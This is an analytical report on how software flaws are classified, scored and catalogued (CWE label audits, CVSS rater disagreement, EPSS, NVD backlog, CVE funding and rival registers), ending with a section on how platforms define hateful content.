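Nong and colleagues give only weak evidence for their other conclusion, that labelling has become worse. The share of contradicted labels was 1 per cent in 2017 and 2.5 per cent in 2018, peaked at 6.1 per cent in 2019, and was back down to 3.1 per cent in 2026. They also report a growing share of labels that were neither precise nor defensible, but the figures they cite are for the tool's own mistakes, so the increase may only show that recent flaws are harder for the tool.

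### How labels go wrong

Most of the 434 confirmed errors fall into six patterns:

| Pattern | Share of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence instead of cause | 23.1% | Reuse of a one-time number, labelled as exposure of information |
| Wrong sibling in the right family | 21.3% | Reading past the end of a buffer, labelled as writing past it |
| Wrong target of an injection attack | 19.5% | Hostile text run as Python code, labelled as an attack on a database query |
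| Confusion about access control | 15.3% | Linking a login to the wrong account, labelled as having no login check |
| Discouraged label in the wrong branch | 10.3% | A setting the program failed to check, labelled "business logic errors" |
| Unsupported extra label | 7.8% | "Command injection" added to two correct labels for malicious web scripts |

CVE-2026-26014 illustrates the first pattern. AES-GCM, a common encryption method, needs a new number, called a nonce, for each message encrypted with the same key. The faulty software picked its nonces at random, so the same one could come up twice. An attacker who sees a repeated nonce can work out the key used to check that messages are genuine, and then forge messages. The NVD labelled this flaw CWE-200, "exposure of sensitive information". A better label is CWE-323, which covers reusing a nonce with the same key.

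Like the xterm flaw, this one can be classified in two ways. An attacker would see an exposed secret, and a programmer would see a reused number. Unlike the schemes of the 1970s, CWE has a rule for choosing between them, and under that rule the flaw belongs in CWE-323. The NVD still labeled it an information leak, even though the published description mentions nonce reuse. A researcher who uses the labels to find cases of nonce reuse will miss this flaw, and anyone counting information leaks will include it by mistake.

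But this case is debatable under the audit's own rules. They treat a label as defensible if it describes a flaw's impact while the other label describes its cause, and CWE-200 arguably meets that test. The researchers counted it as an error because they judged that the evidence contradicted it. Other reviewers might accept many labels of this kind, or reject some of the 990 that the audit accepted as defensible from another angle, so the 3.63 per cent figure depends partly on the researchers' judgement.

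The second pattern may come partly from View-1003. In one flaw in Vim, a text editor, the program read one byte too many from the heap. The description mentioned only a "heap buffer overflow", without specifying whether the program was reading or writing. View-1003 has no entry for heap overflows, so they go under their parent category, "out-of-bounds write", which was wrong for this flaw. The researchers can't prove that the NVD arrived at the label this way, but reads labeled as writes were the only mix-up they found repeatedly. Nearly all the others occurred once, so a short list of corrections wouldn't repair the database.

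### What vague labels are good for

The best defence of CWE is that people rarely need the exact label. For example, a government may want to know whether software makers are still making old mistakes. *CISA warns of persistent software flaws in exploits* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports CISA's finding that 41.5 per cent of the flaws known to have been exploited belonged to types that experts had called "unforgivable" nearly two decades earlier, such as passwords written into the code. Confusing two similar weaknesses within that group would not change the figure. A lecturer showing students how programs mishandle memory also has little need to distinguish a base from a variant.

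The audit supports this defence up to a point. Of the confirmed errors, 80.5 per cent put the flaw in the wrong family, so using broader headings would not remove them. But these errors affect only about 350 of 15,556 records, or just over 2 per cent, too few to distort counts of large families unless the errors are heavily skewed in one direction. The change in how MITRE counted CWE-269 had a far larger effect. When comparing statistics from different years, wrong labels are probably a smaller problem than differences in the level at which the compilers counted.

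This defence doesn't hold for work that depends on the exact weakness. Researchers use CWE labels as the right answers when they train and test programs that detect particular flaws. A program that correctly reports a read will lose marks if the NVD recorded a write, and one that reports the precise weakness may lose marks if the NVD recorded a vaguer one. High severity doesn't guarantee a careful label either, since the audit found about the same share of contradicted labels among critical flaws as among medium ones. This comparison takes the severity ratings as given, though whether experts agree on them is a separate question.

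The reliability of labels varies with the kind of flaw and the organisation that published the record. For cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script in a web page, the tool's label matched the NVD's 89 per cent of the time. For authorisation errors, the labels matched 18 per cent of the time, though the tool was wrong in half of those cases. Among the larger CNAs, exact matches ranged from 39 per cent for Red Hat to 84 per cent for Wordfence, a security company that specialises in WordPress websites. Nong and colleagues suggest using the CNA's name as a guide to how far to trust a label. That may give some CNAs too much credit, since a company that handles mostly web flaws has an easier job than one that handles operating systems.

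Labelling seems to be improving. CNAs supplied a CWE label for 67 per cent of the records behind the 2025 ranking, up from 53 per cent a year earlier, and the share of discouraged labels among the top 25 fell from about 10 per cent to 5. Part of that fall came from the new counting method, but MITRE found a reduction under the old method too. Getting CNAs to correct existing labels is harder. In 2025 MITRE asked 281 CNAs to review 9,468 records whose labels looked too vague or doubtful, and received answers for about a quarter of them. NVD analysts can't easily review the rest because they already have a large backlog.

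CWE 5.0 moves further from the ideal of one place for every flaw. Editors can now record that two weaknesses overlap, and state how a weakness differs from its parent, such as in its behaviour or the resource involved. Bishop and Bailey would have counted an overlap as a defect, but recording it at least lets software detect when two different labels may both be right.

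## Scoring severity: why experts give the same flaw different numbers

Two people can put a flaw in different categories, or give it different severity scores, and both be right. Many companies use these scores to decide what to repair first. Most scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, a US-based non-profit. A rater answers eight questions about a flaw, and a formula turns the answers into a base score from 0 to 10. FIRST intends this score to reflect qualities that stay constant over time and across users' environments, so careful raters should reach the same number, but they often don't.

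### Eight answers and a formula

Most research on scoring concerns version 3.1, which has these base metrics:

| Metric | What the rater decides | Values and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | How close the attacker must get | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
| Attack Complexity | Whether success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
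| Privileges Required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User Interaction | Whether someone else must take part, for example by clicking | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope | Whether the damage can spread beyond the faulty component's security boundary | Unchanged or changed |
| Confidentiality | How much information can leak | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
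| Integrity | How much the attacker can alter | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
| Availability | How badly the attacker can disrupt the component | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

Scope has no weight of its own. A changed scope leads to a different version of the formula and raises two of the weights for privileges. For an unchanged scope, NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives these steps:

1. Combined impact = 1 − (1 − Confidentiality) × (1 − Integrity) × (1 − Availability)
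2. Impact = 6.42 × combined impact
3. Exploitability = 8.22 × Attack Vector × Attack Complexity × Privileges Required × User Interaction
4. Base score = impact + exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place

Suppose an attacker can exploit a flaw over the internet, with low complexity and no account, and the impact on all three properties is high. Combined impact is 1 − 0.44³ = 0.915, which makes impact 5.873. If no user has to do anything, exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887. The sum is 9.760, which rounds up to a score of 9.8.

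If a user must click on something, the last weight drops to 0.62 and exploitability to 2.835. The sum is then 8.708 and the score 8.8. Scores from 9.0 are "critical" and those from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high", so this one answer lowers the flaw's rating from critical to high.

The weights come from expert judgement. FIRST's CVSS committee sorted real flaws into severity grades, then worked with the consultancy Deloitte to find weights that reproduced those grades to within half a point. A combination of answers that the committee considered "high" can therefore score from 6.6 to 9.3, so reporting scores to one decimal place is more precise than the method justifies.

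The formula also gives a score of 0 to any flaw with no impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability. That makes it a poor fit for some flaws in AI models. If a user tricks a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon, the chatbot may leak no private data, alter no files and keep running normally.

### Asking the same people twice

*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 196 people who had been using CVSS at work for an average of 6.5 years. Each participant scored four real flaws from written descriptions. The study focused on three metrics that experts had described as troublesome.

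Participants disagreed on the Attack Vector metric for a flaw in Adobe Acrobat, in which a malicious PDF attacks the program that opens it. About 60 per cent chose "local", since the program is reading a file on the victim's own computer. The other 40 per cent chose "network", since the file usually arrives by email or from a website. The official guidance favours "local", but the researchers found it scattered across several documents.

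Participants disagreed about User Interaction when an attacker had planted a script in a web page, where it runs for every visitor. Under the guidance, this requires user interaction because the victim has to visit the page, but only 58 per cent of participants chose "required". When the victim had to click on a malicious link, 76 per cent did.

Participants did worse on Scope. For each of the five flaws tested, about 60 per cent chose "unchanged" and 40 per cent "changed", whatever the guidance recommended. A typical malicious-script flaw, with low impact on confidentiality and integrity, can score 5.4, 6.1 or 6.5 (medium) or 7.2 (high), depending on the answers for Scope and User Interaction.

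Because the researchers picked hard cases, these figures probably overstate everyday disagreement. But when 59 of the participants scored two of their four flaws again nine months later, 68 per cent changed at least one severity grade. In all, 51 of the 118 ratings changed, or 43 per cent. Half of the ratings concerned weaknesses that some participants didn't consider vulnerabilities, such as a web server that reveals its version number. The rate was almost the same for the other 59 ratings, of which 25 changed. The descriptions were the same both times, so most of these changes look like inconsistency.

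Experience did not make participants more accurate. Those who consulted the documentation while scoring did better, as did those who knew its rules, but about 30 per cent of participants had never read it. All the personal factors together explained only about 12 per cent of the variation in correctness, so Wunder and colleagues mostly blame the metrics and the documentation. Some raters also decide on a score first and then choose values that produce it. One participant admitted to choosing "physical" for Attack Vector to force a low score.

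### 44,180 flaws with two scores

*The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) measures how much organisations disagree in the records that companies use, which surveys can't show. It covers 44,180 flaws that both the NVD and a CNA had scored under version 3.1 by January 2025, and counts how many of the eight metrics differed for each flaw.

For 194 of the 266 CNAs, or 73 per cent, the median was at least one, which means that each disagreed with the NVD about something in at least half of the flaws both had scored. This percentage gives a CNA with few records the same weight as one with thousands. But disagreement was also common when counted by flaw. The final scores differed for 26,931 of 43,997 flaws, or 61 per cent, in the slightly smaller set that the researchers used for their statistical models.

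The 20 CNAs with the most records differed from the NVD on confidentiality for 26 per cent of their flaws, on privileges for 18 per cent, on complexity for 11 per cent and on user interaction for 10 per cent. They differed on Attack Vector for only 5 per cent, so cases like the Acrobat flaw seem to be exceptions. One CNA, VulDB, accounted for nearly half of the differences on confidentiality.

Some disagreements seem to arise because organizations have their own scoring rules. Wordfence, which specializes in WordPress, differed from the NVD on User Interaction for 957 of 2,132 flaws but on Attack Vector for only two. Careless scoring would probably have spread the disagreements more evenly across the metrics.

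Zhang and colleagues also checked whether each source was consistent with itself. Microsoft had given different answers within 207 of 291 groups of flaws with identical descriptions. But Microsoft uses templates, so the same words can describe different flaws. When the researchers also required the same product and CWE category, Microsoft's answers still differed in 75 of 159 groups. The NVD's answers differed in 62 of those 159. Cisco's answers differed in only 4 of 41 comparable groups, and Dell's in none of 20.

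The type of organisation mattered too. When the NVD had scored first, the odds of a difference were 9.8 times as high for research organisations as for other CNAs. They were 1.9 times as high for vendors and 1.8 times as high for emergency response teams, but lower for open-source projects (0.8 times) and hosted services (0.2 times).

Zhang and colleagues seem to misread their own model when they conclude that, where scores differ, vendors rate flaws about 1.2 points higher than the NVD. In the model, vendors score flaws about 1.2 points higher than other CNAs do, and those CNAs score them about 1.5 points lower than the NVD. By these estimates, vendors score flaws slightly lower than the NVD, and research organisations score them about 2.6 points lower.

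The odds of a difference were also about eight times as high when the CNA had scored first. Perhaps CNAs that score second often copy the NVD, while NVD analysts start afresh. The effect was weaker for vendors and research organisations, at about 2.7 and 1.2 times respectively when the model's coefficients are added up. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the NVD tends to follow such organisations, but even for them, scoring first did not lower the odds of disagreement.

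They also report that the share of CNAs with a median of at least one difference fell from 48 per cent before February 2025 to 16 per cent in the following 14 months. But this comparison counts every flaw scored only by a CNA as agreement, so the fall may partly reflect the NVD rescoring fewer flaws. The NVD has since stopped rescoring routinely. Longer descriptions may also have helped, as the share with ten words or fewer fell from over 20 per cent to 2.4 per cent.

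### When both scores are right

To find out why scores differ, Zhang and colleagues showed their results to the NVD, six CNAs and seven other experts. They sorted the explanations into eight causes. The last column below lists a possible remedy for each.

| Cause | How it leads to different scores | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate divergence | The same flaw is more dangerous in one product or setting than in another | None needed, but each score should name its setting |
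| Different categories or products | Flaws with identical descriptions differ in CWE category or affected product | Compare only flaws that match on both |
| Selective explanations | A CNA explains its unusual answers but not its ordinary ones | Explain every answer |
| Human error | Someone submits wrong or incomplete data to the CVE system | Correct the record |
| Thin descriptions | The text doesn't contain enough information to justify an answer | Write fuller descriptions |
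| Unequal information | The CNA has internal details or attack code that the NVD lacks | Share them with the NVD |
| Different models of risk | A flaw allows several attacks, and one rater scores the worst while another combines them | Agree on which attack to score |
| Ambiguous specification | The definition of a metric allows more than one reading | Clarify the definition |

Thin descriptions and unequal information can change scores substantially because NVD analysts may assume the worst when details are missing. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Patchstack as of 04/02/2026* (2026) compares the NVD's ratings with those of Patchstack, a CNA. For one flaw, Patchstack rated the impact on confidentiality "none" and on integrity "low". NIST rated both "high" because the record listed no limiting factors. Those two differences alone raise the score from 6.5 (medium) to 9.4 (critical).

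Legitimate divergence would remain even if experts took more care or had more information. Several companies may sell versions of Linux that contain the same faulty code. If one of them switches on SELinux, a feature that restricts what programs can do, an attack that is easy elsewhere may be hard on its version. The correct score is then lower for its customers than for people who run the code without that protection.

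All products with the same faulty code share a CVE number, but the danger depends on the product around the code, so one CVE number may need several scores. Under the CVSS specification, base scores are supposed to be the same in every environment, and local differences belong in a separate, optional "environmental" score. But a factory setting is part of the product rather than a local difference, because it reaches every customer who doesn't change it.

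In practice it is hard to tell whether scores differ because of context or error. One case Zhang and colleagues examined, CVE-2019-5736, is a flaw in runC, a tool that runs programs in isolated "containers". The NVD and Canonical, which makes Ubuntu Linux, judged the attack's complexity low, and their answers give a score of 8.6. Two other Linux companies, Red Hat and SUSE, judged it high, and their answers give 7.7 and 7.5. Two analysts who had carried out the attack on Ubuntu agreed with Canonical, as one would expect if the attack is easier there.

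But Red Hat and SUSE also shared one description of the flaw, while Canonical and the NVD shared another, so the raters may simply have followed the descriptions. The analysts also thought the attacker needed high privileges, whereas the NVD, Canonical and Red Hat had all chosen "none". A difference in context can't explain this, because Canonical and the analysts were dealing with the same system.

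A fair test would give both raters the same product, settings and technical details. If they then agreed, their original scores had differed because of context or information. If they still disagreed, at least one of them had made a mistake or the rule was unclear. Nobody has run this test on the 44,180 flaws, so we don't know what share of the divergence is legitimate. Of the study's 12 examples, only one involved legitimate divergence, while five involved descriptions with too little detail and five involved raters with unequal information. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so they may not be representative.

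### Revising or replacing the score

FIRST released version 4 of CVSS in November 2023. According to the security company Sophos, raters now classify user interaction as none, passive or active, and rate the impact on the vulnerable system separately from the impact on other systems. These separate ratings replace Scope. Visiting a page with a planted script would probably count as passive, which would settle one of the disputes in Wunder's survey. Even so, FIRST's committee spent several meetings after the release clarifying user interaction.

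Scores also shift when a new version of the scoring system comes out. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) compares 113 flaws scored under both versions 2 and 3. Their average score rose from 6.37 to 7.55. Version 4 still relies on users to supply much of the context. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, its default values assume the highest severity until someone fills in the details of the threat and the local environment. Under version 3.1, only 55 per cent of the people in Wunder's survey used the optional scores at work.

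Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the number with a decision tree. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, describe the version that CISA developed. Users answer four questions:

- Has anyone exploited the flaw or published a way to do it?
- Would an attacker gain partial or total control?
- Can attackers automate the attack?
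- How much would an attack harm the organisation's mission and the public?

The answers lead to one of four instructions: "track", "track*" (watch more closely), "attend" or "act". SSVC combines a severity judgement with a decision rule. Two organisations can properly reach different results, so no central body can publish one answer for everybody. When Koscinski and colleagues applied the tree to 600 Microsoft flaws, they had to run it three times, for low, medium and high stakes.

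They also found almost no agreement beyond chance between SSVC, CVSS and two other systems (kappas between −0.01 and 0.03). This is weaker evidence of unreliability than it sounds, because the systems measure different things, and a flaw that could do great damage may still be unlikely to be attacked.

Most flaws seem to escape attack. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) followed 38,368 flaws published between mid-March and December 2025. Only 40 (0.10 per cent) joined CISA's list of known exploited flaws between 31 and 210 days after publication. Another 92 were on the list by day 30, bringing the total to about 0.3 per cent. The figure varies with the definition used. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported that 1 per cent of flaws found by AI had been exploited. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) cited evidence of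 attacks on around 12,000 flaws a month.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which Jacobs helped to build, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. A machine-learning model updates the estimate daily, using evidence such as published attack code and online mentions. Martinuz and Ceravolo compared EPSS with CVSS by taking the top 5 per cent of flaws under each system, 30 days after publication. The EPSS selection included 16 of the 40 flaws that CISA later added to its list, compared with 5 in the CVSS selection.

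Ties were part of the problem for CVSS. Its eight metrics allow 2,592 combinations of answers but at most 101 scores, and flaws tied at 9.8 filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places on the CVSS list. The researchers chose among these by publication date, but even the best possible choice would have caught only 9. For flaws published in early 2026, CVSS caught 4 of 11 and EPSS caught 3, too small a difference to favour either. The test also left out the flaws that reached CISA's list within 30 days, which were the majority.

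Koscinski and colleagues are harsher on EPSS. They found that fewer than 20 per cent of the known exploited flaws they examined had received a forecast above 50 per cent before joining CISA's list. But forecasts of rare events should seldom be that high, and a company with limited staff mainly needs flaws ranked in the right order. In June 2026, Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced a new version, which its makers say is 23 per cent better. EPSS also doesn't estimate the damage an attack would do, and outsiders can't recalculate its forecasts because the data and model are private. Publishers of CVSS scores must include the rater's answers, so anyone can see where two raters disagreed.

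Lists of exploited flaws don't predict which flaws will be attacked, but a flaw can be added only after someone has attacked it and the list's keepers have found out. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes attacks on decoy copies of OpenEMR, a free medical records system. Attackers began exploiting five OpenEMR flaws within 24 hours of the flaws receiving CVE numbers on 8 November. By 4 December the decoys had recorded attacks on eight OpenEMR flaws, none of which was on CISA's list. Baines works for VulnCheck, which publishes a rival list that includes all eight.

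## Keeping the records up: volume, money and rival registers

A hospital's security software needs more than a CVE number to determine whether the hospital runs a faulty version of OpenEMR. For nearly two decades the NVD supplied the additional information for free, but this work almost stopped in February 2024.

### What scanners need from the NVD

The NVD copies each new CVE record within about an hour of publication. A contractor's analysts then "enrich" it with a severity score, a CWE category, useful references, and a list of affected products and versions. The list uses Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), a set of standard product names that NIST maintains.

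If the statement lists versions 2.0 to 2.4 of a program, a scanner that finds version 2.3 on a company's computer can raise an alert. If nobody has written the statement, a scanner that relies on it will miss the flaw, even if the record describes the product in plain English. About 300,000 users downloaded an average of 22 terabytes a day from the NVD in the 30 days to 7 April 2026, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026).

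Compliance rules add to the pressure. US federal civilian agencies have two weeks to deal with any flaw added to CISA's list of known exploited flaws, so a late product statement leaves them less time to act. FISMA, a federal law, also requires agencies to follow NIST's security standards, and NIST's lawyers call the NVD a core means of carrying out that law. But they concede that no single statute explicitly orders NIST to run the NVD, and no law specifies how quickly it must work.

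### How the backlog grew

NIST's contractor had to be a small business, but a larger company bought the firm in January 2021. NIST managers knew by July 2022 that the firm couldn't compete for the next contract, yet the existing contract lapsed in February 2024 with no replacement.

The NVD lost a major funder at about the same time. CISA had paid nearly $3.8 million in the 2023 financial year, about half of the NVD's funding, and did not renew its support. The official in charge was unwilling to ask for more money, citing other priorities. NIST's leaders did not transfer extra funds until more than a month after enrichment had effectively stopped.

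A new contract began in May 2024, and NIST promised to clear the backlog by the end of September. To do so, it needed to process about 6,200 flaws a month, but it did not exceed 5,000 in any month. The Office of Inspector General estimated that even a fully trained team with no other duties would have processed about 5,300 a month. The backlog grew from 13,000 flaws in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025.

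CISA started its own enrichment programme, Vulnrichment, in May 2024. NIST didn't use the results until March 2025, because its system could not show who had supplied which information. The two agencies used the same contractor and duplicated at least 21,000 pieces of work. The duplication directly wasted only about $200,000, but NIST's backlog grew during the ten months it left finished work unused.

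### Giving up on full coverage

On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every flaw. NIST (2026) explained that submissions had risen 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025. Its analysts had enriched nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year, and still fallen behind. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* lists the three groups that now have priority:

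- flaws on CISA's list of known exploited flaws
- flaws in software that the US federal government uses
- flaws in "critical software" as a US executive order defines it, such as operating systems, web browsers and backup tools

Other flaws still get an entry, but NIST labels them "lowest priority" and doesn't schedule them for analysis. It also moved everything in the backlog from before 1 March 2026 to "not scheduled", which in effect cleared most of the backlog without analysing it. NIST may return to these entries if it has time. The backlog contained no flaws from CISA's list, which limits the danger, and users can request an analysis by email.

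The new priorities suit the government that pays for the database. The OpenEMR flaws, for example, weren't on CISA's list, and medical records software isn't among the types of critical software, so the flaws would have priority only if a federal agency used OpenEMR.

NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when a CNA had already supplied one. The Office of Inspector General had recommended this, estimating that it would free about $800,000 over two years. The office saw little value in a second score because its own specialists, scoring in pairs, had given identical answers for only 8 of 69 flaws. But if scores depend so heavily on the scorer, users who see only one score can't tell that another expert would disagree. NIST had argued that its scores guarded against bias in submitters' scores, though it gave the inspectors no evidence of bias.

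### Counting the records of 2026

CISA's count of more than 67,000 CVEs and VulnCheck's of more than 100,000 are compatible. Both cover records published since the start of 2026, but they are eight weeks apart:

| Counter | Date | CVE records published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Day Clock | First eight months | 57,883 |
| CISA | 18 September | More than 67,000 |
| VulnCheck | 13 November | 100,222 |
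| CVE.ICU | 14 November | 97,664 |

Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, counts every record by its publication date. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) gives the September figure. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares the two November figures, which differ by about 2.6 per cent, perhaps because the trackers treat withdrawn records or publication dates differently.

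The September and November counts imply that about 590 new records were added a day between those dates. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) cites Google's researchers for an August total of 10,740, or about 350 a day. Publication therefore seems to have accelerated sharply in the autumn. One forecast in September was 96,000 for the whole year, which both trackers had passed by mid-November. The total for 2025 was 48,150. At its 2025 pace, NIST could enrich only about two-fifths of 100,000 records.

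Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people using AI to search for flaws. The count is still only a rough guide to how many flaws people are finding, because it also rises when more organisations gain the right to issue numbers, as Zero Day Clock points out, and falls when CNAs bundle flaws. One CNA defended bundling by citing rising volume, according to the CVE Program's board minutes for 5 August. VulnCheck says the share of flaws that attackers exploit has held steady at about 1.4 per cent, so the number exploited has risen roughly in line with the total.

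### One contract for the world's list

On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned in a leaked memo that its contract to run the CVE programme would expire in about 36 hours. About 17 hours later, CISA extended the contract by 11 months, according to CyberScoop's *CVE Foundation eyes year-end launch following 11th-hour rescue of MITRE program*. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE for 11 months* puts the contract's value at $57.8 million. If the contract had lapsed, MITRE would have stopped adding new CVEs, though copies of old records would have stayed online.

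CISA later blamed contract administration and denied that there had been a "funding issue". The distinction hardly matters to users, since either problem could have stopped the list.

CSO's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported in March that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated their contract. Pete Allor, a CVE board member, understood that CVE no longer had to compete for leftover money in CISA's budget. But MITRE has refused to show the contract to the board, and an anonymous source called it "a mystery contract with a mystery number". The programme no longer has a known expiry date, but it still depends on one government for funding.

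The US government pays for only a small share of the CVE records. The Record's *Future of CVE Program in limbo* reported that US taxpayers had funded about 9.6 per cent of those added in the six months to mid-September 2025. Software makers and other volunteers supplied the rest at their own expense. Federal money mainly supports the programme's central operations, including the website and about a dozen analysts. CyberScoop's *Behind the struggle for control of the CVE program* gives estimates of the annual cost ranging from $25 million to $60 million.

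This division of labour probably explains why the CVE list has coped with growth better than the NVD. Each new CNA brings its own staff, while the NVD relies on a central team with a limited budget. If CISA's $3.8 million was half of the NVD's funding in 2023, the NVD had roughly $260 for each new CVE record that year. At that rate 100,000 records would require $26 million, though some costs, such as software development, wouldn't rise with every record.

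NIST can give a finished record to everyone because copying it costs almost nothing, but writing a new one takes an analyst's time, and each user is better off if somebody else pays for that. In *VDB Woes*, Jericho (2026) recalls several free databases that closed, including OSVDB, which volunteers ran for a decade. Jericho writes that users wanted the data but did not want to contribute time or money.

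More money might not have been enough. Jericho, who has worked on commercial databases, argues that the NVD and CVE receive five to ten times as much funding as most commercial rivals and deliver far less. That work may bias Jericho's view, but NIST's slow response to its expiring contract also points to poor management. A second funder doesn't guarantee stable funding either, since the NVD had two until 2024 and lost half its funding when it lost one of them.

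### Rival registers and spare capacity

The scare of 2025 drew attention to several alternatives, which differ in whether they would replace the payer, the database or the numbers themselves:

| Proposal | Who is behind it | What it offers | Would flaws keep their CVE numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union Vulnerability Database (EUVD) | ENISA | A European counterpart to the NVD | Yes |
| Global CVE Allocation System (GCVE) | CIRCL, a response centre in Luxembourg | Independent bodies that issue their own identifiers | Not necessarily |
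| CVE Foundation | Members of the CVE board | A non-profit with several funders to run the existing list | Yes |
| Global Vulnerability Catalog | The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank | A wider board and more varied funding, building on CVE | Probably |

An extra database adds resilience if it uses the same CVE numbers. When NIST falls behind, a company can look up a flaw in the EUVD instead. VulnCheck similarly reserved blocks of CVE numbers so that it could keep issuing them in case of disruption.

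GCVE doesn't need a central body to allocate numbers, so numbering could continue if CVE closed. But while both systems operate, two organisations can give one flaw two different identifiers. Someone would then have to record that the identifiers match, which would bring back some of the translation work that CVE removed.

The greater danger of a split probably comes from law. CSO also reported early talk of amending the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products, to refer to an ENISA identifier instead of CVE. Companies selling in Europe would then have a legal reason to adopt the ENISA identifier. Nicholas Leiserson, one of the Global Vulnerability Catalog's designers, thinks a catalogue loses almost all its value once it fragments and that governments are most likely to cause this, so he wants them to help fund and run the new catalogue.

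ENISA publicly leans towards sharing the work rather than splitting the list. One of its officials told Help Net Security that responsibilities should be spread among trusted bodies while the "shared CVE backbone" stays intact. In April 2026 ENISA was becoming a top-level Root in the CVE Program, which would give it more influence there. So far, the alternative registers seem to be adding spare capacity more than breaking up the shared system.

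Who should pay is harder to settle. Allor, who is also an officer of the CVE Foundation, wants software makers and governments to contribute without gaining a veto. CISA's *Mandate, Mission, and Momentum* warns that private bodies would face conflicts of interest. The warning has some force, because software makers already get the first say on flaws in their own products and would also be funding the body that hears disputes. That is a reason not to rely on industry alone, but other governments could still contribute. After the new contract, the foundation began to reconsider its plans. Allor asked, "Why wrestle the horse to the ground when I can use it bridled?"

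### Plans without deadlines

CISA published a framework for better CVE records in September 2026. It covers governance, participation, infrastructure and the content of records. Its suggested measures include the share of records that meet set criteria and how often records need correction, but it has no targets or deadlines. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck observed that the programme could already calculate many of these measures but doesn't publish them (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). Without a published baseline, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the records are improving.

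Some in Congress want to write CISA's role in the CVE programme into law through the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). By August, CISA officials were warning against rules that would make the programme less adaptable (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). A legal duty would make it harder for CISA to abandon CVE, but it would need to come with funding. NIST's lawyers cite a long list of statutory duties behind the NVD, but its backlog still grew.

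In August, NIST asked the public how to modernise the NVD. The questions included whether today's identifiers, product names and severity scores are adequate for an "AI-driven environment", according to ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026). Comments closed on 13 October.

Product names may be the most urgent of these. Tom Alrich, who leads a group developing an alternative to CPE, told Starks that a "huge and growing percentage" of new CVE records have no machine-readable product identifier. Alrich has an interest in the matter, but the Office of Inspector General found much the same difficulty. Nearly 80 per cent of CNAs were supplying severity scores by August 2025, but even large companies struggled to write product statements that met NIST's standards. CISA stopped writing them in December 2024, partly because they took so long. NIST is building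 a tool that would let software makers submit product names in the right format, which would shift some of the NVD's most time-consuming work to them.

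## Defining harmful content: why moderators and datasets disagree

People who sort social media posts often can't agree on whether a post is harmful at all, or harmful enough to take down. Security engineers, by contrast, may disagree about a buffer overflow's category or score, but almost all of them agree that someone should fix it.

### The parts of a platform policy

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, has one of the more detailed public policies on hateful posts. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* has these parts:

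| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Definition | Direct attacks on people, rather than on ideas or institutions, because of a "protected characteristic" such as race, religion, disability or sexual orientation |
| Examples | Comparing a group to insects, denying the Holocaust, demanding a group's exclusion |
| Severity tiers | Tier 1 includes dehumanising comparisons and slurs; Tier 2 includes insults and calls for segregation. Meta protects migrants and refugees only against Tier 1 |
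| Exceptions | Quoting a slur to condemn it, using it about oneself, satire, some cursing at a gender after a break-up |
| Rules that need context | Attacks on a religion or other idea, which Meta bans only if they are likely to contribute to imminent harm or discrimination against the people associated with it |

The heading above the lists, "Do not post", is the decision rule, but other responses are possible. Under Meta's *Facebook Community Standards*, some content appears only behind a warning screen or only to users aged 18 or over, and X sometimes shows a post to fewer people instead of removing it.

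Moderators also work from internal guidance. In slides about a human trafficking policy, Meta (2019), then called Facebook, considered leaving its public rules unchanged and giving fuller "operational guidelines" only to its reviewers. It decided against this because the two texts would have diverged and made the rules less transparent.

The public text also changes often. Meta's change log lists 25 dated versions of the policy between May 2018 and February 2024, about one every three months. Two research teams that both used "Facebook's definition" may therefore have used different versions.

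### When the category is the verdict

A moderator who calls a post hateful conduct has in effect decided to remove it, unless an exception applies, whereas assigning a CVE number to a software flaw doesn't commit anyone to repairing it. Because the label largely determines whether the post is removed, moderators can be tempted to work backwards from the result they want, as some CVSS raters do, for example by calling a post rude instead of hateful so that it stays up.

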